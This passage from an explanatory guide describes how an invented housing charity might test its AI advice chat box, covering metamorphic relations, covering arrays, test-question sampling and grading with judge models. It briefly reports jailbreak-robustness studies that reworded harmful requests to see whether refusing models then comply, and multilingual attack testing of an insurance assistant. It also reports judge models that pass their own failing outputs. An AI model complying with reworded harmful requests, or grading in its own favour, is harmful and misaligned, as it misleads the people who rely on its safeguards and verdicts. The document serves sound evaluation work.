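$$g(f(q,c)) = g(f(q,c'))$$

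An expected-change requirement says that the two extracted parts must stand in a stated relation $R$:

$$R\big(g(f(q,c)),\; g(f(q,c'))\big)$$

Suppose that in the charity's invented jurisdiction, a tenant gets at least 60 days' notice and a lodger in the landlord's home gets at least 14, counted from the day the notice arrives. If a tenant's notice arrives on 1 March, the output must give 30 April as the earliest leaving date. The date must stay the same if the tenant writes "recieved notice 1 march!! im so scared", but it must change to 15 March if the only difference is that the asker is a lodger.

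The function $g$ leaves out the rest of the reply, which is allowed to vary with the tenant's tone. What the tester extracts can change the conclusion about a system. When Gourabathina and colleagues reworded medical cases in ways that did not change the physicians' majority advice, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B fell by 0.7 points on whether the patient could manage at home, but by 19.5 points on whether the patient needed a test or referral. A tester who extracted only the advice about managing at home would have called the model stable.

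### Finding errors without an answer key

Software engineers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows. For example, a tester may not know the square of a long number, but does know that squaring its negative must give the same result. If the program gives two different results, at least one is wrong.

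*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the procedure in four steps. The tester picks an input, changes it in a stated way, runs the system on both versions, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the required relation. Because the relation is a necessary condition of correctness but not a sufficient one, outputs that break it reveal a fault, while outputs that satisfy it may still be wrong.

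Tax software shows why this approach suits legal questions. Few people can say exactly what a complicated household owes, but the law often determines how its tax should compare with another household's. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rule that a blind taxpayer must receive similar or better tax benefits than an otherwise identical person who isn't blind. Rules of this kind revealed that the developers of an open-source tax program had not correctly updated it for new legislation. The word "similar" matters because a rule that the blind taxpayer must always pay less would reject correct results when the other person owes no tax.

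Comparing more than two cases can catch errors that pairs miss. Under a progressive tax, people with higher incomes must pay at least as much as people with lower ones, but a program that charged everyone a flat 20% would also satisfy that rule. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) therefore compares several incomes to check that each extra slice is taxed at the rate for its bracket. Similarly, the charity can test notices that arrive on 1, 8 and 15 March and check that each leaving date is exactly seven days after the previous one.

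### Faults and false alarms in language models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report the largest trial on language models. They collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The outputs broke the required relation in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The three models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

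Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Many false alarms came from edits that changed the input too much. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so the model's failure to understand the question was not a real fault. Others came from errors in comparing outputs. The program sometimes treated two replies that both meant "unknown" as different, and it treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both correctly described how Charles II was related to Charles I.

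False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when real faults are rare. Moshood and colleagues sent 1,836 altered versions of harmful requests to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused nearly all the originals. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but seemed to comply with the altered version. People confirmed 19 of them, or 6%. In the rest, the edit had changed the request's intent or the model had not complied. The graders were wrong on perhaps 8% of the replies. That error rate would matter little if half the replies were bad, but it accounts for most of the flags when only about one in 200 is. As the charity's system improves, its advisers should expect to dismiss a larger share of the flags they read.

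Checking the edits before using them removes some of this work. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), people judged 94.7% of the edits that an automatic check had accepted to be valid. They also judged 66 of the 108 edits it had rejected to be valid, so the check discarded many usable edits. With only 60 questions, the charity can have an adviser read every altered version instead.

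A relation can also break by chance. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test, for ten runs in total, and only 28% failed all ten times. A date that changes at random is as bad for a tenant as one that changes with spelling, but the charity needs to repeat the test to tell which problem it has.

Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their own system. The charity can manage that many, and each relation an adviser writes applies to many questions.

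### Systems that are consistently wrong

The lodger comparison would expose a chat box that gave everyone the same date, but some wrong answers satisfy both the invariance and expected-change requirements. Suppose the notice dated 24 February arrived on 1 March, and the system counts from the date on the letter instead of the day it arrived. It tells the tenant 25 April and the lodger 10 March. Both dates are five days too early, but they meet the requirements because spelling doesn't affect either one and they are 46 days apart, as they should be.

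Cho and colleagues' data show how common this problem can be. They knew the correct answers to the original questions, so they could check which wrong answers the relations missed. In about 27% of tests the first answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% the first answer was wrong and the relation broke. The relations therefore flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong first answers, although automatic marking makes these figures approximate. In another 11% of tests the first answer was right but the relation broke, which often means the second answer was wrong. An answer key for the original questions alone would have missed those faults.

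Repeating the question doesn't reveal this kind of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all match its meaning. A user who treats agreement between runs as a sign of truth would be most confident about these errors.

Some evidence suggests that more consistent models can be worse in one respect. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce things such as an example of a medical concept, then asked each model whether its own output fitted. The models whose judgments matched their outputs more often also tended to repeat more mistakes from a physician-validated collection, even after accounting for medical exam scores. This is a correlation across only ten models, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes, and the pattern disappeared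 when the researchers compared concepts within a single model. Some models may also look more consistent just because they say yes more readily. Still, a buyer can't assume that the most consistent model makes the fewest errors.

The charity therefore also needs known answers. Its advisers write the correct date for each of the 60 questions and for each version that changes a relevant fact. Spelling and tone variants have the same answer as the original, so most test cases need no new legal work.

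### Invariance where the answer should change

A wrong invariance requirement does more harm than a missing one, because the charity might change a system that was already right. If the charity required identical advice for everyone who received a two-week notice, the chat box would fail the test for correctly telling lodgers that the notice was valid and tenants that it wasn't.

Requiring the same output for everyone can also be a mistake when personal characteristics differ, even though it sounds fair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on ignoring differences between groups, when some differences call for different treatment. A tenant who mentions using a wheelchair should get the same leaving date as anyone else, but may also need to hear about accessible housing. The charity can ask the same question with and without mentioning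 the wheelchair, and require the date to stay the same and the housing advice to change as expected.

The charity also can't tell from the size of an edit whether the right answer should change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that changing two words can alter the right answer, while rewriting a paragraph may not, and that the same edit can be irrelevant under one criterion and important under another. They had people decide which edits should change the verdict, because if a model decided, the test would be checking one model against another.

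They also prove that doing well on invariance places no limit on how badly a system can do on expected changes. Their proof uses two probabilities:

$$S = \Pr[\text{verdict stays the same} \mid \text{the edit should not matter}]$$
$$R = \Pr[\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{the edit should matter}]$$

Testers should report $S$ and $R$ separately, because a system that always gives the same answer ($S = 1$, $R = 0$) and one that changes its answer after every edit ($S = 0$, $R = 1$) both average 0.5, and both are worthless. Chen and colleagues found a large gap between the two measures when they tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When tuned to be steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. An advice system could do better or worse than these judges. The charity's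 expected-change requirement is also stricter, because the date must change by the right amount.

### Whether the test measures good advice

A chat box could meet every requirement about dates and still give bad advice. This is a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test score is evidence for the claim people base on it. The "construct" is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or, here, advice that a tenant can safely act on.

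Professional test designers often neglect this. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure. A reply might give the right date only after eight paragraphs that persuade the tenant to start packing. It would pass because the extracted date is correct, even though the reply is dangerous. The charity can also require that the date appear near the start and that nothing else in the reply contradict it.

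The test can also measure skills the charity didn't mean to test, such as following a format if it accepts only dates written as "30 April". Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model. They recommend testing such skills separately. A wrong leaving date might come from a mistake about the law, a misread message or bad arithmetic, so the charity could test the arithmetic separately by asking the system what date falls 60 days after 1 March. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by leaving out questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge, since a wrong answer might show only that the model lacked a fact.

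*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't track things it shouldn't. The charity can try both on about 30 replies. Advisers who haven't seen which replies passed rate how safely a tenant could act on each one. If the replies that passed are rated no higher than those that failed, or if long replies pass more often regardless of content, the advisers should rewrite the rules before anyone runs the other test cases.

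## Choosing the test questions and contexts

A pass rate depends on which cases are tested. Almost any chat box would do well on 60 simple questions from polite tenants. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but that measure means little for a language model. Ma and colleagues suggest covering a range of tasks, language styles and levels of complexity instead.

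### Where the questions come from

Records of real enquiries are the best guide to what people ask and how they put it. The charity has emails and notes of phone calls from before the chat box existed, but the notes are in the advisers' words, and tenants who never got through left no record. Logs from the chat box will have a different bias, because people stop asking for things it does badly. *MonitrLLM* (2026) compared chat transcripts with people's own notes on how the conversations went. One participant got frustrated and returned to simple tasks that ChatGPT did well. Another continued for 16 follow-up exchanges and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that the replies were inaccurate about 10% of the time, although nothing in the transcript showed a problem. If the charity looks for test cases only among chats with low ratings, it will miss errors like these, as well as errors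 that tenants never notice.

Complaints and other incidents show where the system has already done harm, so every confirmed one should become a test case. But people can report only the errors they discover, and a tenant who moves out on the wrong date may never find out.

Advisers can write questions about situations that nobody has asked about yet, and they know the right answers. But they tend to write like advisers, with the correct legal terms and all the relevant facts in order. Making a question messier may change which law applies. The testing firm Resaro, which tested a legal research assistant built by the Singapore Academy of Law, reports in *Grounding Legal Research* that small changes in how someone frames a legal question can change the correct answer, so each question needs enough detail to have one clear reference answer. The charity can have an adviser set out the facts and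 the answer, and then ask a volunteer who has faced eviction to write the message. The volunteer may leave out a deciding fact, since the pass rules already allow for that.

A language model can write hundreds of questions in minutes, but they follow its usual patterns. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) used three models, each with three styles of prompt, to generate tests for ordinary software. No single run exposed every known type of failure, and one type was exposed by only one of the models. Running one model with all three styles of prompt exposed more types than running several models with the same style. The charity may therefore gain more from varying the style of its prompt than from paying for a second model, though the software in that study behaves much more predictably than a chat box.

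Another weakness of questions generated from the charity's own leaflets is that the leaflets nearly always contain the answers, whereas tenants also ask questions the leaflets don't cover. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency that generates questions from a set of documents, then removes the relevant information piece by piece to see whether the model still tries to answer. The charity can do the same by hiding a leaflet from its search and asking a question that depends on it.

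### Simulated end users

A language model can also play the tenant and hold a whole conversation with the chat box. This lets the charity test what happens when a tenant misunderstands a reply or mentions an important fact late, without putting a real tenant at risk.

It is hard to tell how realistic these conversations are. *LLM Roleplay* (2024) found that adding details such as age or background to a simulated person's description made the wording of their messages more varied, but varied messages can still be unlike anything a tenant would write. The simulated people also sometimes wrote incoherent or wrongly formatted messages, so the researchers had to limit the number of turns and stop faulty conversations automatically.

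*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared simulations with real conversations. People worked out answers to 396 questions from the benchmark MMLU by talking to a model, in 7,336 conversations. The model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict the accuracy people reached with it. Training a simulator on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between its estimates and the real results by more than 20 points on new questions. A charity that has not launched its chat box has no such conversations to train on, so it should use simulation to find failures, not to estimate how common they are.

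Simulation also adds variation between runs, because the simulated tenant may say something different each time. For test cases that begin after ten turns of conversation, the charity has a model draft the earlier turns once and an adviser correct them. Every repeat then uses the same text, which makes the repeats comparable. However, the saved replies come from one version of the chat box, and a later version might not have written them.

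### What testers in Singapore found

Larger organisations also struggle to find suitable questions. In the 2025 assurance pilot run by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, participants in 13 of the 17 projects reported difficulty finding or generating relevant test data. No other practical difficulty came up in more than five projects.

The applications included Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, a scam checker and a bank's email generator. Twelve were for staff and five for the public. All but one were already in use, though seven of these were only in beta or limited to selected users. The organisations most often wanted to test for inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

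Ready-made benchmarks could test for general problems such as toxic content, but they had no questions about an organisation's own documents. Five projects used benchmarks, nine used application-specific data, ten used simulated situations, and seven used adversarial attacks, with many projects combining several of these. Changi General Hospital had good historical patient records, but experts had to annotate them before a program could use them for grading. Other organisations had few records, especially in regulated industries, or faced privacy limits on sharing them. At the airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with staff to describe typical travellers, then used both human ideas and a language model to generate large numbers of questions from those descriptions.

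Two of the pilot's case studies argue for fitting test data to the application. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a health assistant, calls fixed or universal test sets inadequate for real applications, and AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), on the airport chatbot, calls realistic and diverse test data critical. The testing firms sell tailored tests, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The pilot is good evidence of how hard the test data was to get, but it can't show whether tailored questions found more serious faults than standard ones, because the organisers did not ask for test results.

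The pilot became a permanent scheme on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes projects of up to three months, each ending in a published case study. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the scheme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest 13 projects included the legal research assistant that Resaro tested, a clinical guidance chatbot for junior doctors and a hiring assistant. Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms.

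AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes one of the newer projects, which tested a Thai company's assistant for staff with insurance questions. The testing firm Vulcan tried 11 threats with 29 attack techniques in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, for 1,276 test cases in all. It hired native speakers for the romanised Thai. Attacks succeeded less often in romanised Thai, but only because the assistant didn't fully understand the messages. Similarly, a chat box that misunderstands a tenant's imperfect English might give a vague reply that contains no wrong date. Such a reply would fail the charity's pass rule for leaving dates.

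### Common questions and dangerous ones

IMDA recommends including both the inputs that people are likely to send and those where accuracy is critical. These need separate samples. Suppose the chat box always fails when a landlord has already changed the locks, and 1 in 200 enquiries involves this situation. A random sample of 60 enquiries would include one only about 26% of the time ($1 - 0.995^{60}$). An adviser who knows of the danger can write a test question about it.

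The charity therefore draws 40 of its questions at random from past enquiries, with each topic represented in proportion to how often it comes up. Advisers write the other 20 about rare situations in which a wrong answer could cost someone their home. If those situations make up 5% of enquiries, a plain average over the 60 questions gives them far too much weight. To estimate the pass rate tenants would experience, the charity weights each group's pass rate $p_h$ by its share of enquiries $w_h$:

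$$P = \sum_h w_h\, p_h$$

The chat box passes 95% of the common questions and 60% of the dangerous ones, which gives a plain average of 83.3% and a weighted average of 93.3%. The weighted average is the better estimate of the share of enquiries that get a good reply. But it would be a poor basis for deciding to launch, because the chat box fails 40% of the dangerous questions. The charity therefore reports the two groups separately and applies its thresholds to each.

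The mix of test contexts may also differ from the mix in real use. For example, caseworkers may send only a few of the messages but appear in a third of the test contexts, so an average over all contexts would not show what tenants typically get.

Separate sampling helps when failures cluster in situations that somebody can think of, but not when a failure occurs at random, once in 10,000 ordinary questions. If the prompts are independent, catching such a failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 of them. A guest article in the pilot's report wrongly says that about 10,000 are enough, and IMDA's guidance repeats the figure. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only about 63%.

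### Covering 81 contexts with nine

The charity's advisers expect four features of a message, or factors, to affect the answer. Each has three levels:

- Who asks: a tenant, a relative or a caseworker.
- How the message is written: in plain English, in second-language English with errors, or at length and angrily.
- What the asker believes about the law: nothing stated, something correct or something wrong.
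- Where the question comes: in the first message, after ten turns, or after a long pasted document.

Four factors with three levels each make $3^4 = 81$ contexts. With 60 questions and five repeats, testing every context would produce 24,300 outputs, and grading them at two minutes each would take 810 hours. Ten such factors would make 59,049 contexts.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by giving up on complete coverage. Testers choose a set of contexts, called a covering array, in which every combination of levels for any $t$ factors appears at least once. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, a higher $t$ covers more interactions but costs more to run. With $t = 2$, often called pairwise testing, the charity needs only nine contexts:

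| Context | Who asks | How it is written | Stated belief | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant | Plain | None | First message |
| 2 | Tenant | Second-language | Wrong | After document |
| 3 | Tenant | Long and angry | Correct | After ten turns |
| 4 | Relative | Plain | Wrong | After ten turns |
| 5 | Relative | Second-language | Correct | First message |
| 6 | Relative | Long and angry | None | After document |
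| 7 | Caseworker | Plain | Correct | After document |
| 8 | Caseworker | Second-language | None | After ten turns |
| 9 | Caseworker | Long and angry | Wrong | First message |

A simple rule produces the table. Number the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2, in the order of the list above, except that a wrong belief is 1 and a correct one is 2. Let $a$ be the number for who asks and $b$ the number for how the message is written, and run through all nine combinations of $a$ and $b$. The other two columns are the remainders after dividing by 3:

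$$\text{belief} = (a + b) \bmod 3, \qquad \text{position} = (a + 2b) \bmod 3$$

Any two columns are enough to work out $a$ and $b$. For example, subtracting the belief number from the position number gives $b$, and then $a$ follows. No two rows can therefore match in two columns, so the nine rows contain nine different combinations in each of the six pairs of columns. That covers all 54 pairs of levels exactly once, which also makes the table an orthogonal array. No smaller table could work, because two factors with three levels already have nine combinations.

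For $t = 3$, the charity would need 27 contexts. It could run through every combination of the first three factors and set the fourth to the remainder when their sum is divided by 3. Any three factors then determine the other one, so every combination of levels for any three factors appears exactly once. Grading the 8,100 outputs would take 270 hours, compared with 90 hours for the 2,700 outputs from nine contexts. For less regular sets of factors, programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), can generate the table of contexts.

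### Failures that pairwise testing misses

Each context in the table contains four triples of levels, so the nine contexts cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. An angry tenant with a wrong belief about the law is one of the missing triples, although the table has an angry caseworker with a wrong belief and an angry tenant with a correct one. If the chat box gives in to mistaken people only when they are angry tenants, it will pass in all nine contexts. The advisers can renumber the levels to include a triple that worries them, but this removes another. They numbered the wrong belief as 1 so that the table would include a tenant who writes in imperfect English and is mistaken about the law.

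How much this matters depends on how many factors it typically takes to cause a failure. NIST reports that in conventional software, one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. It still warns against testing only pairs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise tests could find from 50% to 97% of faults, and describes a fault in a medical device that occurred only when four factors had particular values. According to NIST, several studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing did. The charity has only four factors, so covering four at a time means testing all 81 contexts.

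Recent evidence from AI models is less encouraging for pairwise testing. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four small open models questions about images. They degraded the image in 20 ways and the question in 20 ways, then tried all 400 combinations. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed every change applied alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers to those combinations were wrong. Rerunning the failures reproduced about 90% of them.

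Wan and Wang had the full results, so they could calculate how many of the affected questions a smaller test would have found. Each method in the table below used 25 combinations per question, the minimum for pairwise coverage in their design.

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected result) | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
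| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke three other models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise arrays did better than random choice, but they missed nearly half of the affected questions. Knowing where other models had failed helped much more. The charity can't expect the same percentages, because the tests used small models answering questions about pictures and the count excluded failures that a single change could reveal. It can still use the method by adding contexts that caused problems for other charities or for an earlier version of its own chat box.

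A covering array also can't test differences that its levels leave out. "Second-language with errors" stands for countless possible messages, and one set of spelling mistakes may cause a failure that another doesn't. Even after Wan and Wang's Qwen models had passed all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, 11–14% of the accepted questions failed under some other combination. The charity's volunteers therefore write new errors for each question instead of reusing one pattern. Factors outside the table, such as which leaflets the search finds, need separate tests.

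When a context fails, the table rarely shows why, because any two of the nine contexts differ in at least three factors. If a question gets the right date in context 1 and the wrong one in context 2, the cause could be the writing, the belief, the document or some combination. The comparison still shows that the AI broke the invariance requirement, since none of these factors should change the leaving date. To find the cause, the charity starts from the failing context and changes one factor at a time.

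The charity could also cover all 81 contexts with the same number of outputs. Shifting the levels in the last two columns produces nine arrays that together contain every context once, and the charity could use each array for six or seven of its questions. Each question would still be tested with every pair of levels. But the pass rate in each context would be based on six or seven questions instead of 60, which is too few for the charity's thresholds, so it keeps the nine contexts for the main test and adds a few dangerous triples of levels afterwards.

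### Keeping questions back

The charity will want to improve its instructions before launch, and it needs questions to try them on. If it uses the same 60 questions that it will later use to decide whether to launch, the final pass rate will overstate how well the instructions work on new questions.

Part of the reason is chance. Suppose the charity tries ten versions of its instructions, each with a true pass rate of 90%, on the 60 questions in one context. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best of the ten will pass about 57 questions on average, or 95%. The charity would pick that version and report an improvement that doesn't exist. Staff can also fit the instructions to the questions without meaning to. If a question about a lodger fails, they might add a sentence about lodgers that fixes that case but causes wrong answers about subtenants.

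The charity therefore writes about 20 extra questions for developing its instructions and does not use the 60 until the instructions are final. The two sets must differ in their questions, not only in their contexts, because someone who has tuned the instructions on a plain version of a question has already seen most of the angry version. Wan and Wang similarly kept all questions and changes based on one image together when they split their data into one set for learning an order and another for judging it.

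If the chat box fails the final test, the charity has to look at the failures to fix them, so those questions can no longer give an unbiased result. They remain useful for checking that the fault stays fixed. The AI Verify Foundation reports that in another of the Singapore projects, which tested a medical school's voicebot, fixing one issue occasionally caused a new one elsewhere. After a fix, the charity should therefore rerun all the tests and add new questions of the same kind for the next launch decision.

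The charity can share its 20 development questions with other charities and publish a few examples, but it keeps the 60 test questions private so that nobody else can tune a system to them. The vendor of a hosted model receives every question the charity sends, so the contract should at least forbid the vendor to train on them.

Questions also go out of date. A new housing law can make a reference answer wrong, and tenants will start asking about problems nobody foresaw. The charity reviews every reference answer when the law changes, and each year it replaces some questions with ones from recent enquiries. It keeps a core set of questions fixed so that it can compare results over time.

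Real enquiries contain personal data. Removing the name and address may not be enough, since a disability, a small town and the date of a notice can together identify a tenant. Careless anonymising can also change what the question tests. Moving a notice by a month might put it under a different law, and tidying the language removes the errors whose effect the charity wanted to test. An adviser therefore invents a new person with the same legal problem, works out the answer again, and keeps the original enquiry out of the test suite.

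## Grading open-ended outputs

A program can collect the charity's 2,700 replies in a few hours, but deciding which pass takes much longer. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and a dangerous reply may differ from a good one only in a date.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A program | A missing phone number, a wrong format, a date that isn't in the answer key | Meaning, such as a reply that gives the right date and then advises leaving earlier |
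| Comparison with a reference answer | Wrong facts, where there is one right answer | Good answers that nobody wrote down, harmful additions, mistakes in the reference |
| An expert | Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for | Whatever a tired reader skims over |
| A judge model | Differences in meaning, across thousands of replies | Legal errors it doesn't recognise, and anything its biases hide |

Grading with a program is cheap and gives the same result every time, but the program checks only what somebody thought to check. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a case in which researchers ran about 80 times as many tests on AI-written code. The larger set of tests caught faulty code that had passed before, and the ranking of the models changed.

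A program can also enforce a different rule from the one the user meant. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes two people who wanted no hashtags in a list of names taken from tweets. Both got a program that looked for the "#" character. This suited one of them, but the other wanted to leave out any brand mentioned only in a hashtag, and the program would accept "Nike" even if the tweets mentioned it only as "#Nike".

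The charity can grade leaving dates by comparing them with a reference, because its advisers have already written down the correct date for each question. The grader has to accept other wordings of that date, because rigid matching can make a stable system look unstable, as Hua and colleagues found.

People measure other graders against experts, but experts are slow, disagree with each other, and are worse than a program at tasks such as counting words. A judge model costs far less than an expert and can assess meaning, so the charity will be tempted to let one grade everything.

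### Criteria that shift during grading

People often don't know exactly what they want from an output until they have seen some bad ones. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners build checks for a system that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The participants had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading.

Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of them also gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study had only nine participants, in sessions of up to 40 minutes, and their criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers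 doubt this because the criteria depended on what the system happened to produce.

This creates a problem for the charity, which fixed its pass rules in advance so that it couldn't bend them to fit the results. It can revise the rules while grading replies to its 20 development questions, then freeze them before anyone reads a reply to the 60 test questions. If a test reply is still bad in a way that no rule covers, the advisers add a rule, regrade every reply, and report the pass rate with and without the new rule.

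The frozen criteria go into a rubric, a written guide that gives each rule with examples of passing, failing and borderline replies and the reason for each decision. The advisers should write it themselves because model-written rubrics can be worse than having none, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

Two advisers then grade the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts. Their disagreements show where the rubric is unclear. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

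$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each adviser passed 90% of replies at random, they would agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Real agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, well below the 0.61 that researchers often call "substantial". If the advisers can't do better after revising the rubric, the rule is probably too vague for people or a judge model to apply.

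### The grader has to know who is asking

Suppose a tenant using the chat box gets advice to visit the landlord and discuss the notice. This advice is reasonable for most tenants, but it could endanger one whose landlord has threatened her. A grader who sees only the reply would pass it in both cases.

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety scores change when the grader knows about the user in *Safe for Whom?*, a study presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They used Reddit posts to write general questions about health and personal finance, with no personal details, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields invented people of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each by 14 facts, such as income and debts. A judge model, OpenAI's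 o3, then scored the same answers for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with and without these profiles.

| What the judge knew about the person | Health advice, average score by model | Financial advice, average score by model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
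| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The answers that scored about 5 ("safe") when graded without a particular user in mind scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when graded for the most vulnerable people. One answer about getting in shape for an event recommended a moderate calorie deficit and at least 1,200 calories a day. That advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

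People often mention their circumstances, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the questions included one, three or five of the facts. For highly vulnerable people, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge given no information about the person. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

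No experts checked the judge's scores, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The judge may also have marked answers down partly because a profile listed many misfortunes, whatever the answer contained. Scoring an answer that a professional wrote for the person in the profile would help test this. But the gap was in the expected direction for all three models in both fields.

In the first experiment, the models knew nothing about the person, so a low score shows a risk and not necessarily a mistake. The charity should record risks and mistakes separately. If a tenant mentions the threats and the chat box still recommends a visit, the advisers record a mistake. If she doesn't mention them, the advisers record a risk, and the charity might change its instructions so that the chat box asks whether the tenant feels safe dealing with the landlord.

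Graders therefore need everything the system received, plus the adviser's note of the facts the tenant left out. They should not know which version of the instructions produced a reply, since they may hope the new one does better. They can't avoid seeing the tenant's tone, so the charity has different advisers grade the replies to the calm and angry versions of a question.

### Biases of judge models

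Invariance requirements can also reveal bias in a judge model. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. They swapped the order, added a fake citation, padded an answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone. Because verdicts also change by chance, they sent each original pair twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed after an alteration.

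Swapping the order of the answers hardly affected the language models from 2026, although earlier judges were known to be biased by position. The researchers also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and which cost about 37 times less. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. This bias matters if the charity is considering a cheap judge of this kind. The chat box may well answer a desperate tenant more warmly than a calm one, and a judge that reacts to warmth would score the two answers differently even if the advice were equally good.

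A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen 3 8B were among the most repeatable, but also had the strongest preference for answers in one position. Position doesn't matter when a judge grades one reply at a time, as the charity's would, but its verdicts could still be consistent and biased in other ways.

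Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which included answers padded with filler, found that most of its five models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. The charity can check its own judge by adding a paragraph of harmless filler to some replies and grading them again.

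Judges also favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could verify, so there was no room for taste. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On a medical benchmark, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hiding the author's name doesn't help much either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%. A judge from a different developer is safer, so the charity has to find out whose model its vendor uses.

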